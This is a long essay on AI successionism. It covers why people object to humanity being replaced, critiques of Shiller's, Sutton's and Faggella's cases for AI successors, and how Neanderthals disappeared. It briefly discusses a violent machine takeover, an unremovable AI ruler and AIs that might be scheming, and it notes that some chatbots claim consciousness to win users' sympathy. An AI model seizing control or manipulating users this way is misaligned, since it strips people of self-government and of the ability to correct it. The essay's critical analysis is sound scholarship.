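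Status quo bias is hard to tell apart from caution. An heir who dislikes an inherited investment can sell it, but humanity probably could not reverse its own replacement. People who want to avoid risking an irreversible change have a good reason to favour the present arrangement, but they would give the same survey answers as people who merely dislike change.

### Fear of death

According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die by attaching themselves to a culture that gives their lives a purpose beyond survival. Reminders of death should therefore make them defend that culture more fiercely. The theory implies that people would dread the end of humanity because it would end every human culture, and that they would dread replacement less if the successor would keep their culture alive.

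In a standard experiment from 1994, some Americans wrote about their own death and others did not. All of them then judged two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the writer who praised it.

Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff describe an attempt by 21 American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants, to repeat this. About half of the laboratories designed their own version from the published description, and the others followed a procedure that incorporated advice from several of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. According to the blog Bayesian Spectacles, statisticians later analysed the same data in many ways, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. *Not so terrifying after all?*, by Treger, Benau and Timko, reports a further set of failures to find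 it.

Klein and colleagues do not rule out that the effect is real. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study at that time. A psychologist who has criticised the theory for decades says his own laboratory has found the effect more than a dozen times.

The failure could mean that writing about death does not make people think about it much. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The students wrote about either death or dental pain. Some of them then completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become words about death. For example, "COFF _ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee". Students who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more death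 words than those who had written about dental pain. This suggests that the writing task makes people think about death only slightly more, and the study did not test whether the task leads people to defend their culture.

These failures do not cast doubt on the ordinary fear of being killed, which gives people an obvious reason to object to a violent takeover. But that fear can't explain why anyone would object to a peaceful replacement that happened centuries after their death. The theory was supposed to explain that objection, but its best-known experiment has not held up well.

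### Losing a job to a robot

Studies of work come closer to replacement because they involve machines taking people's places. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) found that people prefer other workers to be replaced by humans, but would rather lose their own job to a robot. The Psychologist reports that in the initial studies, 67% of participants preferred human replacements when they imagined watching a company replace its staff, but only 40% did when they imagined being on the staff themselves. Big Think reports a similar pattern for a group of 300, with figures of 62% and 37%.

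The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) describes 11 studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America. The researchers found the same pattern among people who had recently lost their jobs. They explain it by saying that people compare themselves with other people more than with machines. Losing a job to a colleague suggests that the colleague is better, whereas few people feel humiliated when a machine outperforms them. Yet participants thought robots were the greater threat to their economic future.

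Whether people prefer a human or a machine replacement depends on whose job it is and on whether they are thinking about their pride or their livelihood, which a simple aversion to machines doesn't explain. If people feel the same way about being replaced as a species, an AI successor might hurt their pride less than a human rival would. They might mind Bernal's altered humans more than a machine built from scratch, because they would compare themselves with the altered humans. The wish to stay distinct would also make the closest rival the most troubling.

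It is hard to say which of the two situations the replacement of humanity more closely resembles. Like the threatened worker, a person who thinks about it today belongs to the group that would lose its place. But if the replacement is a century away, it will happen to other people, and that person is more like the observer.

Losing a job is only loosely comparable to a species losing its place. Someone who loses a job still lives in a society that humans run, and can vote, claim benefits or train for other work. A species that loses its place may have nobody left to appeal to. The job studies were also about who should do the replacing, on the assumption that somebody would. People who object to the replacement of humanity mostly want no replacement at all, so letting them choose the successor would not remove their objection.

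### Why some people welcome replacement

Those who welcome replacement may have psychological motives too. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, traces their view to cognitive dissonance. Most people who work on advanced AI have heard the argument that humans might lose control of much more powerful minds. They help build those minds anyway, and almost all of them want to think of themselves as good. Successionism relieves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes for building a successor that will be better than humanity.

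The essay lists other sources of discomfort that the same belief can ease. People are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, and they dread a catastrophe. They also want to be on the winning side of history, and after several centuries in which technology mostly made life better, they find it hard to believe that the next advance could be a disaster. The essay argues that when many people feel such tensions, ideas that ease them will spread whether or not they are true.

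Successionists can draw on existing contempt for humanity, as when Faggella writes of "dumb apes", and on the moral prestige of campaigns against racism, which makes a preference for humans sound like bigotry. They can also call AIs our children. Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, compares AI to children whom people guide and teach but do not control. According to the essay, some chatbots also spread softer versions of these ideas, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win its users' sympathy and attention.

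This is plausible, but the essay contains no experiments or surveys. Its author grants that people more often ease the discomfort by believing that the risk is low, or that it is better if the good guys build AI first, than by adopting successionism. So discomfort alone can't explain why a particular person becomes a successionist.

The essay's most testable claim is that people feel more discomfort the closer they are to building advanced AI. If so, successionism should be more common among AI developers than among outsiders who know just as much about AI. Employees of several AI companies did attend Faggella's symposium, but he chose the guests, so their attendance doesn't show how common the view is among developers. Even a proper survey would leave open whether building AI makes people successionists or successionists choose to build AI. People can also reach such views without building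 AI, as Bernal did when he looked forward to altered humans long before anyone was building it.

The author considers successionism false and dangerous, but mostly explains why it spreads rather than arguing about whether it is true. One reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. The objection is fair, because a person who warns that AI will kill everyone can also feel like a hero, and has friends and perhaps a career that depend on the warning. The author replied with somewhat similar concerns about belief in doom, and agreed that more than one example would have been better.

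Dissonance can also make people think less of AI, as it apparently did with the robots in the mines. People who want AIs to do unpleasant work have a motive to deny that AIs have minds, and an experiment supports this. AI builders with guilty consciences also have a motive to believe that AI minds are magnificent, but no experiment yet supports this.

### The explanations compared

| Cause | What it predicts about replacement | Strength of evidence |
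|---|---|---|
| Fear for the group's future | People object more if replacement seems likely, harmful and hard to stop | Moderate for nations and ethnic groups; indirect for humanity |
| Wanting humans to stay distinct | People mind a humanlike successor more than a strange one | Mixed; people preferred perfect copies of humans to imperfect ones |
| Bias against robots | People accept a living successor more readily than a machine with an equal mind | Fairly good for shop assistants; indirect for successors |
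| Fear of losing control | People mind a self-governing successor, even one that can feel | Fairly good for AI in general |
| Preference for the existing state of affairs | People object to any successor, and would object to humans taking over from machines | Good for everyday choices; thin for replacement |
| Fear of death | People object less if the successor keeps their culture alive | Weak; the standard effect failed in a large replication |
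| Discomfort of building dangerous AI | Successionism is most common among AI developers | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |

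## What would make a replacement bad

Knowing why people are averse to being replaced does not tell us whether they are right. Their aversion is a reliable guide if they usually feel it when a replacement would be bad and usually don't when it wouldn't. Testing this requires saying what would make a replacement bad, and people who argue about replacement often have different answers in mind.

### Five ways a replacement could be bad

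People might die early or suffer during the change. That would be bad whatever came afterwards.

A replacement might be bad because the people affected did not consent to it. This objection is about how the replacement happens, so someone can believe that a world run by machines would be better than this one and still think it wrong to impose it. But it is hard to say whose consent counts. Nobody can ask the unborn, and one objector can hardly have a veto over everyone else.

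The successor might have no experiences. Nothing could then be good or bad for it, and on many views a galaxy full of such machines would be worth no more than an empty one.

A successor that did have experiences might be miserable, or be content while pursuing something worthless. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* considers measuring a posthuman's happiness by its reward function, the score it tries to raise. By that measure, a paperclip-making machine is happy whenever it makes a paperclip, yet few people would celebrate a universe full of paperclips. For those who would, the same measure can be tested on something simpler, such as an electrical switch.

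Lastly, people might lose particular things they love, such as languages, friendships and projects. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined someone who learns that they will live a normal lifespan but that everyone else will die thirty days after they do. He thought many people in that position would lose interest in work like cancer research, because its point depends on people existing later. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that building such beings could give people's lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after theirs. A successor could take over some human projects, such as a mathematician's unfinished proof, but it would not fulfil a couple's hope that their great-grandchildren will speak Welsh.

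Getting something better does not always make up for a loss. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing they already have, even when they could exchange it for something somewhat more valuable.

### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that people should eventually make humanity extinct so that artificial creatures with better lives can use its resources.

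1. People will be able to create artificial minds with whatever morally relevant traits they choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices and frailties, so these minds will have much better lives than humans.
3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when they can do so at a comparatively low cost to themselves, even if this changes who will exist.
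4. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
5. Humanity could die out at little cost to the people alive at the time.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines people having artificial progeny instead of children, or each generation being much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. He claims only that replacement is the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, and leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, since people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have.

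Many people doubt that anyone can build a conscious mind. Shiller argues that neurons control human behaviour, so engineers who can copy what neurons do can build creatures that act as humans do. People already credit animals with experiences on similar grounds. He concedes that a sceptic may reasonably say nobody could ever know whether such a creature felt anything. But he thinks this does not affect the moral question, and that the sceptic may have to reconsider as the science of consciousness improves. He is right, but the doubt still matters a great deal for an irreversible step. If there is a 30% chance that the successors feel nothing, there is a 30% chance that replacement ends all experience of the human kind or higher.

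One objection to the premise about vices is that imperfection is part of what makes human lives good, since an achievement is worth more if one might have failed. Shiller replies that designers could include any imperfections that help. They could make creatures that die, have gambling problems, or look for love and mostly fail to find it. It would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery, and nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later.

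This is a good reply, but it depends on the designers knowing what makes a life go well, which philosophers have argued about for more than two thousand years. By Shiller's own account of human nature, the designers would be callous, biased and inclined to act against their own interests.

Another objection is that people could use technology to improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and AI is advancing much faster than psychology. But creatures as wise and caring as the ones he imagines would presumably be good at medicine, and might well cure ageing in the humans who made them.

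Shiller derives his principle about future generations from the widely held view that it is wrong to get rich from activities that cause severe global warming. Large policy changes affect who has children with whom, so the people who suffer from the warming may owe their existence to the policy that led to it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. If the policy is wrong anyway, the reason must be that people should not choose lower well-being for whoever comes next when they could choose higher. Shiller sees no clear way to accept this as a reason against making the future worse while denying that it is also a reason to make it better.

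One can accept all this about future humans but not about machines. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, whose work Shiller draws on, argues that parents who can choose between possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life. But few people think that a couple should stay childless because strangers could use the same money to raise a happier child. Shiller regards the machines as humanity's own children and thinks it doesn't matter that they would be made of silicon. If they are more like the strangers' child, his principle requires far more than the principle about global warming.

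The premise about resources is the easiest to reject. Shiller pictures humans and artificial creatures sharing one planet, where humans take up a great deal of land and food. But the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so successors able to travel between them could leave one to humans and give up almost nothing. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests a similar compromise, in which current human values govern the surrounding region of space and distant regions go to producing as much value as possible. Shiller himself allows that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities for diversity. If a few humans can stay while using few resources, the argument supports sharing and doesn't require extinction.

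In discussing harm to people alive at the time, Shiller mostly considers whether they would be comfortable. But in surveys most people say that human extinction would be bad, and if they want humanity to continue, ending it frustrates that wish however pleasant their last years are. Shiller likens attachment to one's species to biases in favour of one's own sex or race, and asks readers to set it aside. Setting it aside is reasonable if the attachment rests on a belief that humans are worth more, but less so if it is a preference, because on many accounts people's well-being depends partly on whether they get what they want.

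Shiller grants that anyone who finds his conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt one of his premises. In a footnote, he considers it about as plausible as his conclusion that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end suffering in the wild and free up more resources. Readers who find that equally hard to accept may suspect that he is wrong to treat every living thing as a use of resources that should give way to a better one.

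### Sutton's argument that succession will happen

The replacement Shiller describes happens only if people choose it. But Richard Sutton told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave a four-step argument.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
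2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The two steps about research are plausible, but the other two are less secure. The lack of a world government makes AI hard to stop, yet in 1987 countries without one agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. As for power, Sutton remarked in the same conversation that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs. Those who do control them are not generally the most intelligent people alive, so intelligence and power can come apart, at least within a species. (Between species Sutton's claim has a better record, as any zoo demonstrates.)

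Even if all four steps are true, they show only that succession will happen. The sun will eventually make the Earth too hot for life, and nobody thinks being inevitable makes that good. To conclude that succession is good, Sutton would need another premise, such as that whatever gains power deserves it. That premise would also justify every successful conquest in history. Sutton did not assert it, and he said that succession could turn out well or badly.

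He gave separate reasons for feeling positive. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also sees it as one of four great stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. Until now the most interesting things have copied themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. This may well be a momentous change, but momentous changes can be bad, like the asteroid impact that killed most of the dinosaurs.

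Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted the four steps but did not find kinship reassuring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. When Sutton said that he was open to change because the present situation is pretty bad, Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was also change, and a Russian who disliked the tsar had good reason to ask what would come next.

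Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession. If succession is inevitable, trying to prevent it altogether is pointless, but people still have good reason to resist bad successions if some are better than others and they can influence which one they get.

Near the end of the conversation, Sutton said it was very important that change be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that succession will happen whatever people want. If people can't refuse it, he can't rely on their consent to make it acceptable.

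### What a successor would have to be like

Dan Faggella, who organised the 2025 symposium, thinks an AI should take over only if it is a "worthy successor", morally valuable as well as capable, so that people would gladly let it govern. He emphasises that it must be conscious and must keep developing new powers and forms of its own. He calls these powers "potentia", Spinoza's word for a thing's power to act and to go on existing. Shapiro, who once held a similar view but now rejects it, takes the word to mean something like the spark of life. He describes Faggella as believing that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

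The astronomer Martin Rees also puts consciousness first, as the title of his interview with The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, indicates. According to Faggella's summary, Rees thinks that wasting the chance of a far more diverse future would be worse than losing the human species.

Faggella's requirement of consciousness excludes the paperclip machine. His requirement of growth is harder to defend, because power is useful for both good and bad purposes, and an intelligence that kept finding new ways to torment its rivals would still count as growing. Neither requirement concerns how the successor takes over, so a conscious, growing intelligence that killed everyone next year could meet both. People would hardly be glad to let it govern, which suggests that meeting both requirements is not enough to satisfy the definition.

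Scott Alexander, replying to Page in Astral Codex Ten, asks more of a successor. He also starts with consciousness, and thinks that whether a successor has it may depend on luck. If consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, anything clever enough to outcompete humans will have it. But it may accompany only a few of the useful ways of processing information. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing resembling them.

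Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of the same model, and he is unsure whether a large group of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. A single vast mind might be no worse than a nation if its experiences were rich enough. But it would have nobody to love or argue with, so anyone who thinks relationships are a large part of what makes life good has a reason to share Alexander's preference for distinct individuals.

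His remaining concern is art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some would survive in almost any capable agent, since even an AI that only makes paperclips needs physics, but others might not. Alexander suspects that art comes largely from the human urge to show off, and that music is a by-product of how the human brain works. An AI that engineers had heavily optimised for one goal might lack both.

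Alexander's argument is a good answer to Page's confidence that digital minds will turn out well if people let them be free. He concludes that successors he would be comfortable with won't appear by default, and that making one worth being proud of takes the same work as making one that people could trust to decide humanity's fate. A successionist can accept everything he says about consciousness and still ask why music should matter to minds that don't miss it. If music matters only because humans love it, losing it is the same kind of loss as losing the Welsh language.

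### Four cases

People often object to a replacement for several reasons at once. The table shows which of the five considerations count against each of four imagined futures.

| Consideration | Violent takeover by unconscious machines | Gradual merging | A ruler humans did not choose | Peaceful fading-out with happy conscious successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or suffering during the change | Yes | Possibly, for those left out | No | No |
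| Lack of consent | Yes | Possibly | Yes | No |
| No experiences | Yes | Probably not | No, since humans survive | No |
| Bad lives or worthless aims | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the ruler | No |
| Loss of particular human things | Yes | Some | Self-government, at least | Yes |

**Violent takeover.** If unconscious machines kill everyone, all five considerations apply, and Shiller and Faggella would object as readily as Musk did in 2015, so this case does little to settle the wider dispute. If the killers are conscious and happy, like the aliens in Alexander's thought experiment, the deaths and lack of consent still make the takeover bad. Alexander compares it with English colonists wiping out Native Americans, and says it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for objecting. Only someone who cares solely about total happiness would have to approve, and only if the killers'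 happiness outweighed the victims' loss.

**Gradual merging.** People who merge with machines need not die or lose consciousness, and they could keep their languages and friends for a long time. The difficulty is consent, because people who merge as their best chance of surviving superintelligence, which Sam Altman argues it is, have not chosen very freely. People might also agree to each small change without anyone having chosen the result.

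The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* raises the question of who would own the computers on which digital minds run, and predicts that the rich would not let most people join them. It also predicts that minds able to share memories at will would eventually blur into one, the loss of individuality that worries Alexander. Sutton, who looks forward to succession, warns that a digital mind absorbing what another has learned might also take in viruses or hidden goals, and that "you can lose your mind this way".

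Defenders of merging usually argue that it would make people better off. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, regards this as the only morally compelling reason for becoming posthuman, and questions whether the argument succeeds. The benefits of a life that nobody has lived yet are hard to weigh. Whether merging is bad therefore depends heavily on the details, and a person could reasonably welcome some versions and oppose others.

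A future in which an AI makes the important decisions could be bad because humans did not choose their ruler, even if everyone lives comfortably. Bentham's Bulldog defends something close to this future, arguing that AIs could be more virtuous than humans, much more intelligent, and fast enough to handle crises that outpace human thought. But Bentham's Bulldog also argues that before people hand over most decisions, they should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and should have seen them do well at lower stakes, such as running a company. The AIs should also have stable preferences but be willing to revise their values for good reasons.

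Bentham's Bulldog compares this handover to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them. But voters can remove a government they dislike, which they probably could not do with a superintelligent one. The essay also proposes giving digital minds political rights, and they would eventually be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. That would make the handover more democratic, but humans would be permanently outvoted.

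The blogger Bentham's Bulldog mainly replies that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them, since moral mistakes could be enormous. For example, one theory holds that the best population is the one with the most total happiness, while another holds that adding a person is good only if their life is better than some minimum level. A world that is ideal by the second theory might contain about 1% of the value possible by the first, and one that is ideal by the first might be actively bad by the second. The blogger also doubts that humans would act on the right answer even if they learned it.

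That is a serious argument for wanting wise decision-makers, but it is also a reason to fear this arrangement. If so much depends on a disputed theory, a ruler that chose the wrong one would do immense harm, and people could not correct it. Even a ruler that chose correctly might leave humans worse off. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that some digital minds might benefit far more than humans from the same resources, and so have stronger claims to state aid. A fair ruler might then give humans less without violating anyone's rights. Teslo's complaint that humans would no longer determine their own future would apply even if the ruler made no mistakes.

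**Peaceful fading-out.** In this case, as in the earlier thought experiment, a future generation freely chooses to have no children, and its successors are conscious, happy and busy with worthwhile things. Nobody dies early or is forced into anything, and the successors meet Faggella's conditions and most of Alexander's. Real history would probably be messier. Humanity would not end if even a few thousand people kept having children, so a fully voluntary fading-out requires almost everyone to agree. People would also have to be sure that the successors were as happy as they seemed. These are doubts about whether the case could happen, but the thought experiment assumes that it does.

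*If Human Extinction “Improves the World,” Should We Oppose It?*, a forum post by a utilitarian, argues that objecting to such a future is mere bias. The writer imagines people choosing a world from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they will be born human or AI, and expects them to pick the one with the most happiness. John Rawls, who made the veil famous, thought people behind it would reject utilitarianism, so the result is less certain than the post assumes. A reader replied that the charge of bias is correct if only happiness matters, but if the preferences of existing people matter too, there is nothing wrong with their wanting their descendants to be human.

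*Why I am not a successionist* appeals to intuition instead. Its writer imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The writer thinks this differs from one species evolving into another, and would prefer human descendants to spread through space rather than a better successor, even if they did so more slowly and with less total value. The story works partly because the llamas sterilise the chimpanzees, presumably without asking. If the chimpanzees had wanted no more children, the story would be much less horrifying, and the remaining objection would be closer to a pure objection to being replaced.

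The remaining objection could come from attachment to particular human things. The successors might perform Mozart and keep Welsh in use, but no child would again learn a lullaby from a human grandmother. The objection could also come from a preference for humans as such, which would persist even if the successors had their own grandmothers and sang the same lullabies. None of the other considerations counts against this future. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* makes the related point that anyone who says what determines value has to allow that replacing humans might be best by that measure.

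People who recoil from this future are mistaken if only impartial value counts, because the danger they are reacting to doesn't exist. But if their attachments also count, they are right that something they love is coming to an end.

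## How earlier human species were replaced

The ancestor argument relies on earlier species that lost their place to a successor and might have objected. Neanderthals are the usual example. But a species can end in several ways, some of which involve no rival.

A species may be replaced through gradual change in its own lineage, the natural counterpart of transformation. Every child belongs to the same species as its parents, but small differences add up, and after several hundred thousand years the descendants look so unlike their ancestors that palaeontologists give them another name. The date when the old species ended depends on where palaeontologists draw the line, and nobody alive at the time could have noticed the change.

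One population may displace another without fighting, by taking over the land and food it depends on. If the residents keep raising slightly too few children to replace themselves, they will eventually disappear.

One population may also absorb another. The two interbreed, the children grow up in the larger group, and after enough generations the smaller group no longer exists separately, though many of its members have living descendants. The Neanderthals were probably partly displaced and partly absorbed.

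### The overlap in Europe

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* reached Europe from Africa more than 45,000 years ago and overlapped with Neanderthals there for at least 5,000 years, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024).

Neanderthals and modern humans could have lived in Europe at the same time without living in the same areas, however. For France and northern Spain, Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) estimate a much shorter overlap in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) used stone tools as evidence and found at least 3,300 years of overlap on the upper Danube and hardly any in northern Europe. The date Neanderthals disappeared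 is also uncertain. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes groups still living in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago, but traces of modern carbon can make an old bone seem too young, so the latest dates are the least secure.

*Homo sapiens* did not advance steadily either. According to UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate*, archaeologists found a *Homo sapiens* child's tooth from about 54,000 years ago in Mandrin Cave in France, where layers left by *Homo sapiens* alternate with Neanderthal ones. Apparently the newcomers died or moved on, and the Neanderthals came back. Sümer and colleagues sequenced the genomes of people who lived about 45,000 years ago in what are now Germany and the Czech Republic. These people belonged to a population of a few hundred that has no living descendants.

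One Neanderthal lineage had also replaced others. Several lived in Europe until about 65,000 years ago, when one from southwestern France spread across the continent, according to Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*. Cosimo Posth, who led the research, thinks the ice age had already killed the groups further north.

### Neanderthal DNA in living people

Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024). Sümer and colleagues estimate the share at 2% to 3%. Different people carry different pieces, and in 2014 the geneticists Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey recovered about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome by combining these pieces.

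The length of the Neanderthal pieces shows when the interbreeding happened. A child with one Neanderthal parent inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes, and recombination breaks them into shorter segments in each later generation. After *t* generations, the average segment is roughly 100/*t* centimorgans long (a centimorgan is a unit of distance along a chromosome), so after 80 generations it is a little over one centimorgan.

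Two groups used this clock in 2024. In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) compared more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and concluded that nearly all the Neanderthal DNA came from one extended period of interbreeding, between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Sümer and colleagues studied the genome of a person who lived soon after the interbreeding. The Neanderthal segments in it pointed to interbreeding 56 to 98 generations before that person lived. At 29 years per generation, that means 45,000 to 49,000 years ago, which agrees well with the first estimate.

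Research since then has mostly examined where the interbreeding happened and who took part. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) found that the Neanderthal DNA in living people resembles that of a Neanderthal from Croatia slightly more than that of one from Belgium, so most of the interbreeding probably took place outside northwestern Europe. Another 2026 study concluded that the interbreeding was mainly between Neanderthal men and *Homo sapiens* women. *Cercetătorii au găsit dovezi despre încrucișarea dintre neanderthalieni și oamenii moderni* (Hendrik, 2026) notes that nobody knows whether these unions were peaceful or violent.

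Genes had also passed from the modern human lineage to Neanderthals long before. *Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on Neanderthal origins, cites estimates that Neanderthals got about 5% of their ancestry this way 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. The Neanderthals who met *Homo sapiens* in Europe therefore already had distant ancestors from that lineage.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

There were never many Neanderthals. Akey's team estimates their breeding population at about 2,400, according to UNIAN. Offord's *Homo sapiens Might Not Be Responsible for Neanderthal Demise* describes simulations that researchers in the Netherlands ran in 2019, in which inbreeding, small numbers and bad luck were enough to drive Neanderthals extinct.

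The inbreeding part of this explanation now looks doubtful, at least for western Europe. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France. The best-preserved genome had no sign of recent inbreeding, and harmful mutations had not become more common over time. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) quotes Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, as saying that this population "does not seem to be dying out". The population disappeared soon afterward.

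By contrast, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp fall in Neanderthal numbers between about 45,000 and 42,000 years ago, based on mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. The two results may be compatible, because the best-preserved Belgian genome is about 45,000 years old, from around the start of the fall, and a population can collapse faster than its genes deteriorate.

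Climate is another possible cause. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* (2022) found that Neanderthal sites in parts of Iberia ended as plant growth fell and the land could feed fewer large herbivores. Neanderthals lasted longer where conditions were steadier. But they had survived bad periods before. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimates that their habitat had shrunk about as much around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago.

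The obvious difference the last time was that *Homo sapiens* was present. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, found that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* occupied similar niches, so they would have competed for the same food. In November 2026 Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues published thousands of simulations of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. Discover Magazine's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction* reports that climate alone wiped out the Neanderthals in fewer than 2% of runs, though it often emptied particular regions. The risk of extinction rose sharply once *Homo sapiens* spread in large numbers, because they settled land that Neanderthals would otherwise have returned to.

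*Homo sapiens* did not have to be cleverer than Neanderthals to replace them. In a model reported in Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026), *Homo sapiens* could live at densities about 25% higher, and Neanderthal groups far from their neighbours were the most vulnerable. Nobody can count the real populations to check the model.

The remaining explanation is absorption. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculate that small but repeated arrivals of *Homo sapiens* could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. That is longer than the two species seem to have overlapped in most of Europe. If *Homo sapiens* had joined Neanderthal groups, late Neanderthals should also have carried their DNA, but geneticists have found none of recent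 origin in the 16 Neanderthals they have checked from the last 50,000 years. All 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia older than 40,000 years, however, contain Neanderthal DNA. One possible reason for the difference is that the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among *Homo sapiens*.

Cold periods probably reduced and scattered the Neanderthal population, *Homo sapiens* kept it from recovering, and some Neanderthals had children with the newcomers. No one knows exactly how much each factor contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

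### Denisovans and *Homo erectus*

Geneticists discovered the Denisovans in 2010, from a finger bone in a Siberian cave. They were a sister group of the Neanderthals and lived in Asia. Some people in New Guinea and the Philippines get several per cent of their DNA from them. Sümer and colleagues infer that *Homo sapiens* interbred with Denisovans after interbreeding with Neanderthals, because every population with Denisovan ancestry also has the shared Neanderthal ancestry. In 2025 researchers identified a nearly complete skull from Harbin in China as Denisovan, but there are still very few fossils, and nobody knows when or why the last Denisovans died. *Homo sapiens* clearly absorbed some of them, and the rest may have been displaced or died out beforehand.

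*Homo erectus* appeared nearly two million years ago and spread from Africa as far as Java. Many palaeontologists think that some African populations gradually evolved into later humans, which would make *Homo erectus* an ancestor of both Neanderthals and living people. Other populations changed little. The youngest known fossils, from Ngandong in Java, are between 117,000 and 108,000 years old, and *Homo sapiens* probably arrived there tens of thousands of years later. If so, *Homo erectus* evolved into its successors in Africa but died out in Java without a successor.

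### What evidence of resistance could exist

Members of a species can object to being replaced only if they notice it. Suppose that the Neanderthals of France and northern Spain declined by 99% over 2,900 years, the longest overlap with modern humans that Djakovic and colleagues estimate. Over 100 generations of 29 years, the population would have shrunk by about 4.5% per generation, so a band of twenty would have lost about one person in each. Real declines are less smooth, and some bands no doubt starved in a single winter, but the survivors would have known only that the winter was bad. According to Live Science, the last Neanderthals probably never realised that they were among the last.

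Many Neanderthals may never have met a modern human. Archaeology Magazine reports that when researchers simulated Iberia between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago, the two populations did not meet in most runs.

Archaeologists have found a few wounds that might have come from fights between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal man from Iraq, had a deep cut in one rib. In 2009 Steven Churchill and colleagues tested weapons on animal carcasses and concluded that a light thrown spear could have made the cut. They suspected *Homo sapiens*, who are thought to have had such spears when Neanderthals did not, but the cut could also have come from an accident or another Neanderthal. A young adult Neanderthal from Saint-Césaire in France had a healed skull fracture. Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues attributed it in 2002 to a blow from a sharp tool, but no one can tell from the bone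 who the attacker was.

At Goyet in Belgium, somebody butchered and apparently ate several Neanderthals. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the victims they could sequence were women or girls and two young boys, none of them close relatives. Chemical traces in the bones suggest that the victims came from elsewhere. This looks like violence against outsiders, most likely by other Neanderthals, since bone tools from the region suggest that *Homo sapiens* had not yet arrived.

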